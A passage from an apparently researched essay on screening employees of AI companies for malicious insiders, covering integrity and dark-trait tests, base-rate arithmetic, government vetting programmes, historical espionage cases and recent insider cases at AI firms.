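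Together the three traits accounted for about 28% of the variation in misconduct, which is a lot for a personality measure. However, the formula behind this figure gives psychopathy a negative weight. Psychopathy overlaps strongly with the other two traits and adds little predictive power of its own, which can make its weight negative. O'Boyle and colleagues think this is most likely an artefact, but an employer who scored applicants with this formula would still rate them as less risky for giving psychopathic answers.

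Every study in the analysis relied on people's descriptions of themselves. Some questionnaires ask about arrests and fights, which can also be counted in the measure of misconduct, and this overlap can inflate the correlation. Few of the studies had used the questionnaires to screen anyone, and those few used almost entirely clinical psychopathy scales. O'Boyle and colleagues concluded that existing measures of dark traits appear inadequate for selecting staff.

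People can describe themselves inaccurately without lying. *What is malevolence?* cites newer research showing that people have at least partial insight into their dark traits, contrary to an early theory that psychopaths cannot see themselves as others do. But narcissists are harder to assess through self-description, because they often believe what they say about themselves. The essay gives the example of Amy Carlson, a cult leader who usually thought she was a deity called Mother God. She admitted at least twice, once in tears in front of her followers, that she was an ordinary person, so a questionnaire would have given a different result on those days.

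### Interviews

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an impression. In a structured one, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores each answer against a fixed scale. The interviewer typically asks candidates to describe a time when they had to deal with a particular problem.

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recalculated how well common selection methods work and ranked structured interviews highest. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the new estimates with those the field had used since 1998. The estimated validity of structured interviews had fallen from 0.51 to 0.42, that of unstructured interviews from 0.38 to 0.19, and that of integrity tests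 from 0.41 to 0.31.

The earlier estimates were too high because researchers had misapplied a routine correction. If a company hires only people with high scores on a test, its employees' scores fall within a narrow range, which weakens the correlation between score and performance. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. They had taken the size of the adjustment from studies of applicants, where this narrowing can be severe, and applied it to studies of existing employees, whom companies had mostly chosen by other means. About 80% of studies are of existing employees, so the error was widespread.

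All of these figures concern job performance, usually as a supervisor rates it. A structured interview that identifies good engineers may not help identify honest ones, and an able spy would do well in it. The findings still have some bearing on character. Sackett and colleagues observe that the most predictive methods mostly sample the job itself, while general measures of personality do worse. An interviewer cannot sample the theft of model weights, so the nearest equivalent would be to ask how a candidate has handled confidential material or what they did when they disagreed with an employer, and then to call people who were there.

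The averages also hide large differences between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues give integrity tests an average of 0.31 for job performance, but estimate that the figure is 0.05 or below in about a tenth of settings. A company that buys a test with a good average may therefore get almost nothing from it, and would not know unless it checked.

### Applicants who fake

Ones and colleagues concluded that faking does not destroy the validity of the tests. The applicants in their data had every reason to give the answers that employers like, yet their scores still predicted how they behaved. The results do contain some signs of faking, though. The correlation between scores on overt tests and the misconduct that people admitted to was 0.99 for employees but only 0.46 for applicants, a difference they attributed to applicants distorting their answers.

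Their argument works for employers who want fewer thefts across thousands of shop workers, but it is much weaker for an AI company worried about one malicious person. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 76,835 applicants who took personality-based tests, or about 77 people, had been malicious in the sense that matters here. If all 77 had faked their answers perfectly, the correlation between scores and lateness in the whole group would hardly have changed, so the tests could have kept their average validity while missing every malicious applicant.

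Tests of character are likely to work less well on dangerous people than on ordinary applicants, because dangerous people have more to hide and those who plan ahead can prepare. An intelligence service can also obtain a commercial test and coach its agents on it. O'Boyle and colleagues note that asking coworkers doesn't solve the problem either, because the better someone is at manipulation, the less likely coworkers are to notice it.

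Chatbots probably make these tests easier to fake. The large reviews of integrity tests and dark traits appeared a decade before ChatGPT, so none of the applicants they covered could have used it. An applicant who takes a questionnaire at home can now paste each item into a chatbot and ask which answer a cautious employer would prefer, so he no longer needs to be good at judging what other people want to hear. He can also use the chatbot to rehearse a structured interview. Supervising the test in person stops applicants from using a chatbot during it, but they can still practise with one beforehand.

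Companies also sell AI systems that claim to infer personality from a recorded interview, a game or a piece of writing. Sackett and colleagues report that readers asked them how such tools compare with older methods, and say that they were also waiting for enough evidence to tell. A system that learns to reproduce people's questionnaire scores will also reproduce the errors in those scores. One that learns from essays may end up assessing text written by another AI. Text that someone wrote years earlier, without a job in mind, would be harder to fake, but collecting it is far more intrusive.

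### Why most alarms would be false

Even if nobody lies on a character test, most of the people it flags can be harmless, because dangerous people are rare. If an AI company had 5,000 staff, five of them malicious, and used a test that caught 80% of malicious people and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, the test would flag four malicious people and about 250 harmless ones. Fewer than one in sixty of those flagged would be malicious, and the test would clear the fifth malicious person.

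The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of people who are malicious, *s* the share of malicious people whom the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* at 0.1%, *s* at 80% and *f* at 5%, the chance that a flagged person is malicious is about 1.6%. The test works, since it raises the chance sixteenfold, but the starting point is very low. Catching all malicious people instead of 80% would barely change the result. For half of the flagged people to be malicious, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.08%.

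The US National Research Council used the same reasoning in its 2003 review of the polygraph, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions and looks for stronger reactions to the ones that matter. Honest people can react strongly too, for instance because they fear nobody will believe them. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a fairly accurate test. The examiner can choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure.

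| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enough to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient enough to avoid most false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

One employee in a thousand is a spy, the same base rate as in the imaginary AI company, but the polygraph wrongly flags about 16% of loyal employees, compared with 5% for the imaginary test. Nearly 200 loyal employees fail for each spy who fails. The lenient setting reduces that to about 20 but lets most of the spies through. No setting avoids both problems. The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the US government to rely on in screening its employees.

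A company could treat the result as a reason to look further. If it gave the 254 flagged people a second test, just as accurate and based on entirely different evidence, about three malicious people and a dozen harmless ones would fail both, few enough for investigators to look at closely. But the second test would have to make different mistakes from the first. Someone who lies calmly to a questionnaire will probably lie calmly to an interviewer, and then the second test helps much less than in this example. Each extra test also lets more malicious people escape if the company acts only against those who fail all of them.

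Ones and colleagues reject the claim that low base rates count against integrity tests. They argue that critics wrongly assume every applicant would get the job without the test. A company with 100 applicants for one post has to turn away 99 of them, most of whom would have been honest. If it chooses by lot or by a bad interview, it rejects honest people just as often. A valid test makes it more likely that the person hired is honest.

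This is a good answer for hiring, but it does not cover existing staff, who would keep their jobs if they were not wrongly flagged. For the 250 harmless people in the example, a flag could mean an investigation, lost access or dismissal, and many of them would become aggrieved insiders. Ones and colleagues also accept that a test's usefulness to an organisation depends on the base rate, even if its validity does not.

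Even a perfect test for dark traits would raise false alarms, since most people who have them never sabotage anything. *What is malevolence?* reports that about 3% of people who took an online survey of dark traits gave sets of answers that its contributors would find concerning in someone with significant influence over very powerful AI. At that rate, the test would flag about 150 of the 5,000 staff, of whom at most five would be malicious.

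### What a weak test still buys

A test that catches 80% of malicious people and flags only 5% of the rest would be far better than any that research on character supports.

Suppose that dangerousness and test scores each vary between people along a bell curve, as height does, and that together they follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.2. The company rejects the 10% of applicants with the worst scores and otherwise hires as before. What share of the most dangerous 0.1% of applicants does it turn away?

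People in that group average about 3.37 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean for dangerousness. Only about one person in 740 is more than three above it. With a correlation of 0.2, a typical member of the group is expected to score about 0.67 standard deviations worse than average on the test (0.2 × 3.37). The worst 10% of scores, which are rejected, begin at 1.28 standard deviations worse than average, so the expected score is about 0.61 better than the cut-off. Scores vary around the expected value with a standard deviation of about 0.98, so the chance of rejection is about 27%.

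If the scores were unrelated to how dangerous people are, the answer would be 10%. Even a weak test therefore removes more than twice as many of the most dangerous people as chance would. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations and cut-offs.

| Correlation between score and dangerousness | Company rejects worst 1% | Worst 10% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 17% | 63% |
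| 0.2 | 5% | 27% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 39% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 53% | 93% |

A weak test achieves little if the company rejects only a few people, but a good deal if it can reject half. The earlier example assumed a generously accurate test. Under the same model, a test would need a correlation of nearly 0.7 to catch 80% of the most dangerous people while flagging about 5% of everyone. With a correlation of 0.2, a test that flagged the same number of staff would find, on average, fewer than one of the five malicious people.

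The gain looks smaller once the company fills its posts. In a company of 1,000 where one person in a thousand is malicious, the chance of at least one malicious person is about 63%. If the company instead rejected the worst-scoring 10% of applicants and hired others who passed, the chance would be about 56%. Reducing the number of people with access from 1,000 to about 800 would lower the chance by about the same amount.

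Whether this screening is worthwhile depends on how much each rejection costs. For every 1,000 people hired, the company turns away 111 whom it would otherwise have taken and ends up with 0.19 fewer malicious people on average, or roughly 600 rejections for each malicious person avoided. If, for illustration, each rejection costs the company $20,000 in extra searching and lost talent, avoiding one malicious person costs about $12 million. A stolen frontier model could easily do more harm than that, so the screening can be worthwhile even though nearly everyone it excludes is harmless.

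Rejecting applicants because of a character test makes most sense when the company has many applicants of almost equal ability, since it loses little by passing over one of them, and when the post gives access to something like model weights or post-training data. It makes least sense when the applicant is a rare specialist, or when the company could simply remove the dangerous access from the post. Dismissing current staff on such evidence would be much harder to defend, because each mistake would do more harm. This reasoning doesn't address what the company owes to the people it wrongly turns away.

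All of this assumes that the correlation found among ordinary people also holds among the most dangerous, which may not be true. Suppose an intelligence service coaches its agents so well that none of them scores in the worst 10%. The company then rejects a tenth of the honest applicants and none of the agents, so the share of agents among the people it hires rises by about 11%. The test would still help against impulsive or careless people who had not prepared for it. But a company that relaxed its other defences because everyone it hired had passed would be worse off than one with no test.

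### What a better measure would have to show

Better measures of character are worth developing even if none is perfect. Companies already judge character, mostly by impression and gossip, so a noisy test only has to improve on that. Few people hold the most dangerous kinds of access, so a company could spend far more on testing each of them than a supermarket spends on testing a cashier. It could also test people before promoting them, when it has years of their conduct to compare with the results. Several weak measures can also be combined into a stronger one if their errors differ.

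Some tests do not rely on what people say about themselves. Researchers have compared people high and low in psychopathic traits by how much their pupils widen at distressing pictures, how strongly they startle and how their brains respond to frightened faces. The differences tend to be small, and a difference between two groups is a poor guide to any one person. Police forces sometimes stage situations, such as having someone hand an officer a wallet full of cash, to see what the officer does when he does not know he is being watched. O'Boyle and colleagues mention conditional reasoning tests, which look like tests of ability but are meant to reveal how someone justifies his behaviour to himself.

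Measures that are hard to fake tend to be noisy, so an easily faked questionnaire may predict better on average, even though some people lie on it. Psychologists have also worked on the problem of faking for a long time, which makes an easy breakthrough less likely.

A new measure would need to predict the later behaviour of people who badly wanted the job and had tried to beat the test. The evidence of that behaviour would have to come from someone other than the people tested. The measure would also have to add something to the interviews and references that companies already use. Given what happened with integrity tests, someone other than the seller should do the study and publish all of the figures.

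The hardest requirement to meet is a large enough sample. If a test catches 80% of malicious people, researchers would need results for around 60 of them to estimate that rate to within about ten percentage points. If one employee in a thousand is malicious, finding 60 would mean following some 60,000 employees until their intentions became known. No AI company is nearly that large, and nobody would wait for 60 attempts at sabotage before evaluating a test.

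Researchers will have to use a more common outcome instead, such as copying files without permission, lying about outside work or repeatedly breaking security rules. These acts resemble the real danger more than lateness does, though still not closely. A group of AI companies could test everyone they hire, keep the scores from managers, and compare the scores with security violations a few years later. Because the scores would not affect hiring, the companies would also see how people the test would have rejected turned out.

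## Records from nuclear, biological and intelligence work

For decades, governments have vetted people who handle nuclear weapons, dangerous germs and state secrets, and some of the people they cleared betrayed them anyway. The files on those people provide evidence on whether harmful insiders mean harm from the start or change after they join, a question that test scores cannot settle.

### When the intention to do harm arises

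The most quoted British figure comes from the 2013 Insider Data Collection Study, published by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), now the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). Only 6% of the insider incidents in the study were cases of deliberate infiltration, according to *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, a police science magazine article that sets out Paul Martin's views. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015) describes the other pattern in the same data, in which employees joined with no malicious intent and their loyalties changed afterwards.

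The study counted anyone who exploited legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intended to. This includes clerks who defraud their employers as well as foreign agents, so the 6% is not the share of spies who were already spies when they joined.

The US Defense Department's research centre PERSEREC keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. The department set up the centre in response to the case of John Walker, a Navy radioman who worked with codes and was caught in 1985 after betraying the service for 20 years. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) used the database's files on 173 people. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209, including some who leaked secrets to the public or broke export laws. Herbig treats the 67 people who began in 1990 or later as the best guide to the present.

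| Americans who began espionage since 1990 | Share of the 67 |
|---|---|
| Volunteered | 60% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | about 24% |
| Recruited by family or friends | about 16% |
| Succeeded in passing information | about 75% |
| Received no payment | 68% |
| Had money as a motive | 28% |
| Had divided loyalties as a motive | 22% |

Volunteers made the first approach themselves, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Being a volunteer doesn't mean that someone took the job in order to spy. The term covers an analyst who planned to spy while still a student, but also one who joined out of patriotism and wrote to an embassy ten years later.

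The figures suggest that an investigator who concentrates on bank statements and passports would miss many spies. Money was a motive for 45% of those who began spying in the 1980s but for only 28% of the recent group, and two-thirds of the recent group received no money. The 2008 study found that 65% of American spies were native-born, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy. A growing share held no security clearance, so even a perfect clearance system would have missed them.

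Insider attacks often follow trouble at work. Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, discusses a US study of people who used computer systems to get back at their employers. In 62% of the cases, a bad experience at work had triggered most of what they did. Whitty (2021), in *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat*, examined 99 insider attacks in Britain by interviewing investigators, managers and coworkers who had known the insider. She found disgruntled employees, but also other types, such as show-offs, addicts and career criminals. A criminal records check might expose a career criminal before he joins, but it would do little to keep out a show-off.

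### What the files leave out

All these studies cover only insiders whom somebody noticed, which skews the kinds of case they contain. As Schneier pointed out in criticizing the American study, a network failure is much easier to notice than a theft, so the known cases will include too many angry saboteurs and too few thieves.

The bias could be large without overturning the British finding. If investigators caught infiltrators only a fifth as often as they caught other insiders, the true share of infiltrators would be about 24% instead of 6%. Infiltrators would make up half of all insiders only if they were about 16 times harder to catch. That is conceivable for trained foreign agents, but not for ordinary fraudsters who take a job to steal.

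Screening also distorts the figure. Many of the organisations in the study presumably checked their recruits, and anyone they rejected could not become an insider there. The share of infiltrators could therefore be low because hardly anyone tried to infiltrate, or because the checks worked very well.

A count of incidents also gives a leaked memo the same weight as a stolen bomb design. Martin and Mercer think insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. Foreign recruitment should therefore worry an AI company more than its share of the case files suggests.

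The figures still support spending heavily on safeguards after hiring. But checks at hiring may also help, even against someone whose intentions change ten years later, because he may have been in serious trouble before he joined.

### How governments run a screened workforce

The US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, considered whether biologists needed a similar programme. Its report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, lists the checks such programmes may include: a background investigation, a medical examination, a psychological evaluation, drug and alcohol tests and a credit check. Some programmes also use a polygraph, despite its poor accuracy in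 screening.

Much of this screening continues after people start work. They typically have annual physical examinations, random drug tests and further psychological evaluations. They must report their own problems and those of their colleagues, and their supervisors watch for changes in behaviour. The aim is to check reliability as well as loyalty. For example, a missile technician whose doctor prescribes a strong sedative may lose access for a few weeks, even though no one doubts his loyalty.

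Besides personnel checks, the nuclear programmes rely on guards and locks, safety rules, and inventories that account for every piece of material.

Security clearances cover far more people. Since 2017, US agencies have judged applicants by the 13 guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which include allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Officials weigh the whole record, including how long ago something happened and what the person has done about it. For example, they treat a debt to a foreign businessman that the applicant tried to hide as much more serious than an old hospital bill that he is paying off.

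For most of the system's history, investigators rechecked people only every five or ten years, so a bankruptcy or an arrest in between could go unnoticed. Under continuous vetting, computers check criminal, financial and other records and send alerts to officials, who decide whether to investigate.

Biologists face a narrower check. US law restricts access to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that it treats as severe threats to people, animals or plants. Anyone who needs unescorted access to one must pass a Security Risk Assessment. Applicants give their fingerprints and answer questions about crime, drugs and mental health, and officials search federal databases. Approvals lasted five years in 2009 and have lasted at most three since 2012. The FBI learns automatically if the police arrest an approved person, and by 2009 it had begun comparing approved names with a terrorist watchlist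 about every six months. Scientists who lose access can appeal.

Fewer than 1% of applicants turn out to belong to one of the barred groups, which include people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, most nationals of countries that sponsor terrorism, and suspected terrorists and foreign agents. NSABB took this low rate as a sign that laboratories screen out unsuitable people beforehand, or that the prospect of the check deters them. But one would also expect a low rate if the barred groups have little to do with the danger, and an embittered scientist with a clean record belongs to none of them.

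### Why nobody can count the attacks prevented

The number of people a screening programme rejects is a poor measure of how many attacks it prevents, because nobody learns what those people would have done. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare screened people with similar unscreened people who had the same access, and no government will let unvetted staff handle nuclear weapons for such a study. Comparing nuclear bases with university laboratories does not help either, because the bases also have guards, locks and inventories, any of which might explain a clean record.

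Even if researchers were allowed to compare a screened workforce with an unscreened one, they probably couldn't tell whether screening worked. Suppose a workforce of 10,000 unscreened people carries out one attack every ten years on average, and screening halves the rate. The chance of no attacks in ten years would be 37% for the unscreened workforce and 61% for the screened one. It would be unsurprising if neither had an attack, and researchers would then learn almost nothing about the effect of screening.

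Failures are easier to document. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) points out that people accused or convicted in several major US espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening. This shows that screening misses some people, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many others it stopped.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

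In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick since 1980. He had helped investigators examine the evidence. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

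The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, led by a psychiatrist, then studied his medical records with a judge's permission. Its 2011 report described a long history of mental disturbance before the Army hired him. He had been obsessed with a sorority and had broken into its houses. The panel concluded that this history should have disqualified him, and that the Army could have discovered it if anyone had pursued the records.

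If the panel and the FBI are right, Ivins fits the usual pattern of an insider who turned after joining, in his case about twenty years later. But there were warning signs before he started, and nobody followed up the available information. This was a basic failure, and avoiding it would not have required a better test of character.

However, the panel had the advantage of hindsight, because it knew whom the FBI blamed before it opened the files. Many people receive psychiatric treatment and never hurt anyone, and a rule that excluded everyone with a history of mental illness would discourage scientists from seeking treatment. The break-ins are better evidence than the diagnoses, because they show what Ivins was prepared to plan and conceal.

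The rules Congress passed after the attacks might not have excluded him either. On mental health, they bar only people whom the authorities have formally declared mentally unfit or committed to an institution. They don't affect a scientist who sees a psychiatrist voluntarily and keeps working.

There is also some doubt about whether Ivins did it. The FBI had traced the spores to a flask in his care, partly by comparing genetic variants, but in 2011 a committee of the National Academies concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Investigators had other evidence, such as the unusual hours he spent alone in the laboratory, but it was circumstantial. They had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid a settlement worth millions of dollars. Hatfill's case is also relevant to any argument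 for psychological vetting that relies on Ivins, because it shows that suspicion can fall on the wrong person.

### Klaus Fuchs and Robert Oppenheimer

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941. Once he understood what the work was for, he offered its secrets to the Soviet Union. British security officers had reports about his politics but did not consider them serious enough to justify losing a physicist the project badly needed. When Britain sent him to the United States in 1943, the Manhattan Project cleared him because it relied on British assurances. From Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, he passed details of the plutonium weapon to a Soviet courier. He confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers read Soviet messages that pointed to him.

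Fuchs began spying soon after the British took him on, and was already a spy when the Americans admitted him. He would therefore count as an infiltrator in American records but not in British ones. This matters for any industry in which companies lend staff to partners or accept each other's checks, because each organisation may assume that another has checked properly.

Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory where Fuchs worked. His wife, his brother and several of his friends had been communists, and Army security officers objected to clearing him. General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, overruled them in 1943 because he thought Oppenheimer was essential. After the war, Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and made powerful enemies. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his clearance. The majority cited his associations and defects in his character,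 even though the board that heard the evidence had found him loyal. The US government annulled the decision in 2022, saying the process had been flawed.

A lax rule on communist ties let in both the spy and the man who led the work on the bomb, and a strict one would have kept both out. Political background was a relevant clue in 1943, but screeners could not use it to tell the two men apart, and excluding everyone who shared it would have done the project enormous harm.

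Oppenheimer's case also shows how a judgement of character can become a way to punish dissent. Groves knew most of the facts about Oppenheimer's past when he cleared him, but by 1954 Oppenheimer had also spent years giving unwelcome advice. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company might argue against releasing a model and then fail a review of her "judgement". To avoid this, a company would have to write down its criteria in advance and let someone outside the dispute apply them.

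### What the biosecurity board concluded about psychological tests

When NSABB considered a national reliability programme for pathogen researchers, it first listed the qualities they ought to have. They should have no felony convictions, terrorist ties or record of professional misconduct. They should be emotionally stable, take safety rules seriously and be hard to coerce. The board found some of these qualities very difficult to measure, and it was unclear whether having them made anyone less of a threat.

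The board debated psychological testing at length. Tests can detect major mental illness, and employers use them to screen airline pilots and nuclear workers. Subtler problems are harder to detect, and the board judged that identifying someone with malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". A serious programme would also need a baseline for each person, regular retesting and full medical records, which most universities were not equipped to handle.

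NSABB was just as sceptical about checks on money and personal life. Heavy debt, an affair or many foreign contacts might expose someone to pressure, but none of them shows that the person would give in. The board called credit checks essentially meaningless as a measure of vulnerability because the researchers ranged from graduate students to tenured professors, whose finances differed so much.

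The board therefore advised against a mandatory national programme. Such a programme might do more harm than the insiders it was meant to stop, by driving talented young scientists into other fields and moving research to countries with looser rules. It could also isolate pathogen researchers from other scientists, which the board thought might raise the risk.

These are sensible worries, but NSABB relied heavily on a lack of evidence. It found little proof that reliability checks identify dangerous people, which is different from proof that they do not. It did not apply the same standard to its preferred remedy, engaged leaders and close teams, which it recommended because the people it consulted kept recommending them. Nobody had shown that those measures stop attacks either. It also reached its verdict without a briefing on how the authorities had vetted Ivins, the scientist accused of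 the anthrax attacks, and two years before the panel on his case reported.

Some of NSABB's smaller recommendations are still worth following despite this objection, because they take little effort. It advised laboratories to telephone previous employers rather than rely on letters of reference, and to check public records of scientific misconduct. It also wanted the government to shorten the list of select agents or divide it by danger, so that the strictest rules applied only to the most dangerous agents. In 2012 the government created a top tier of agents and required laboratories that hold them to assess the suitability of staff before and during their access.

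The board put a lot of faith in colleagues who report worrying behaviour. It wanted laboratories to teach staff that reporting is not "snitching", and to tell them where to take concerns about senior people, since students may be afraid to report a professor.

Experience elsewhere suggests that many people will stay silent. In a study by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, employees received three increasingly obvious mock approaches modelled on real foreign recruiters' messages. *Economic Espionage* found that employees reported no more than 39% of such incidents. Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk* gives the example of Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot 13 people dead. He had openly supported extremist beliefs and sent alarming emails about martyrdom, yet the Army promoted him shortly before the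 attack.

### Faster background checks with AI

NSABB objected to full security clearances partly because the expense and the months of waiting would put academics off. The wait may be getting shorter. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June on the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most US background investigations. One of its officials described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bringing the result to a human.

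Faster clearances would be less of a burden for people who can easily find work elsewhere, and would make it practical to check people again each time they gained new access. But finding a debt in an hour rather than three months doesn't help an investigator judge whether the debtor would sell secrets. If the software dismisses a police report as irrelevant, the person who reviews the case at the end may never see it. The agency's claim is about time, so a buyer would also want to know how often the system misses something that a careful investigator would have found.

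### What carries over to AI companies

In some ways, model weights are more like pathogens than warheads. A missing warhead leaves a gap in the inventory. NSABB pointed out that counting test tubes offers little protection because a living pathogen can be grown from a tiny sample. Similarly, a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. An AI company therefore cannot rely on inventories as nuclear security does, and has to control and record who reads the files.

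Keeping a malicious person away from the weights of an unreleased frontier model does more good than keeping him out of one pathogen laboratory among many, because the weights exist only where the company or its partners have stored them. Most select agents also occur in nature, so someone whom a laboratory turned away could still look for them in soil or in sick animals, which limited what any check on staff could achieve. Openly published AI models are the nearest equivalent, since vetting does nothing to keep people away from them.

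Strict security was routine for nuclear staff, whose field was secret from the start, while biologists were used to universities, open publication and foreign colleagues. AI companies fall between the two, since they keep commercial secrets but hire many people from universities. NSABB's warning about losing talent applies to them, which is a reason to follow its advice to divide the work by how dangerous it is. A few dozen people who can copy model weights or change the last stage of training could go through demanding checks, and everyone else through ordinary ones.

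Some measures, such as the two-person rule, are easier for AI companies to adopt than for biological laboratories. Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* lists a general lack of support for the rule among the themes of the board's consultation. In a laboratory, the rule requires a second trained person to be present while the first one works. In software, a programmer can approve a colleague's change from another city an hour later, and many teams already work this way. The rule still depends on the two people not colluding.

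Former staff are a bigger problem. CPNI (2021) counts them among the insiders an employer should watch for. A pathologist who resigns has to leave the samples behind, but an AI researcher takes her knowledge of training methods with her, and checks on current staff don't cover how she uses it.

NSABB's reliance on engaged leadership applies least well to AI companies, because it assumes that the leaders are trustworthy. In the government programmes, an official outside the laboratory can remove its director's access, as the disease-control agency can for pathogens. At an AI company, the security staff who would have to remove the chief executive's access work for the chief executive. Copying the government's checks without that outside authority would leave the most powerful insiders unchecked.

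The nuclear practice of suspending access without blame looks easier to copy. NSABB observed that worrying behaviour usually has a temporary personal cause, such as a divorce or a death in the family. A company can suspend someone's access to model weights for a month with much less disruption than grounding a pilot causes. If the person keeps her salary and standing, she has less reason to hide the problem, and colleagues may be more willing to mention it when the likely result is a month of other work instead of dismissal.

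## Insider cases at AI companies

AI companies have a much shorter history of insider cases than nuclear programmes or pathogen laboratories. By December 2026 a jury had convicted one engineer of stealing AI secrets, and another was awaiting trial over a hidden recorder. The other cases are known from a lawsuit, company statements and press reports, and their facts remain largely untested.

| Case | Access and act | Motive | How it came to light | State in December 2026 | Could a check at hiring have caught it? |
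|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Software engineer; copied files about AI data centres | Business ventures in China | Company investigation | Trade-secret conviction; appeal pending | Probably not |
| Hidden recorder, OpenAI | Engineer; allegedly recorded executives' meetings | Disputed | Room check | Not-guilty plea; on bail; trial due in January 2027 | Probably not |
| Engineer who left xAI for OpenAI | Allegedly took confidential files | Allegedly, to help a competitor | xAI's lawsuit | Civil claim | Very unlikely |
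| Changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot | Staff; altered its standing instructions | One well-meant, by xAI's account; the other unknown | Users noticed | No known charges | Probably not |
| False identities, Anthropic | Job applicants; no access yet | Unknown | Company filing | Anthropic expects more | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Contractor's access; let in unauthorised users | Unknown | Press reports | Responsibility not established | Not by checks on Anthropic's own recruits |

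### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several technology companies before Google hired him in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, his job gave him access to confidential details of Google's supercomputing data centres, covering the chips, the cards that network them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine to train large AI models. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded files on these subjects to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files.

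The motive seems to have been commercial. Prosecutors said that within months of the first upload, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded a company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes a Zhisuan document that cited experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". Ding allegedly did not tell Google about either company and had an intern use his badge at the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

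According to the original indictment, Google noticed in December 2023 that he had uploaded files while in China. He allegedly told an investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google searched his earlier activity only after learning this, and found a year of uploads.

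In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese state talent programme late in 2023, after the period the judge considered. The US Department of Justice quotes his promise to help China reach an international level of computing power. Some later press reports still say he stole for China and leave out the August ruling.

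Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay a fine and restitution. In October, while Ding was appealing his conviction, the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Google hired Ding three years before his first known upload. A check at that point would presumably have found an engineer with good qualifications and an ordinary career. A ban on Chinese nationals would have kept him out, but it would also have excluded a large part of the field's talent. A second check in 2023 would have had a better chance of catching him, but only if the investigator had looked at Chinese company records or start-up events. Asking Ding about outside work would have achieved little, since he was hiding it.

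### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in the executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Executives used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, had joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He had no authority to enter the room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

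OpenAI kept its suspect on staff for several days. On 5 October, security cameras allegedly filmed Alfozan entering the room and looking behind the television. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that staff found a second, similar device that day in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

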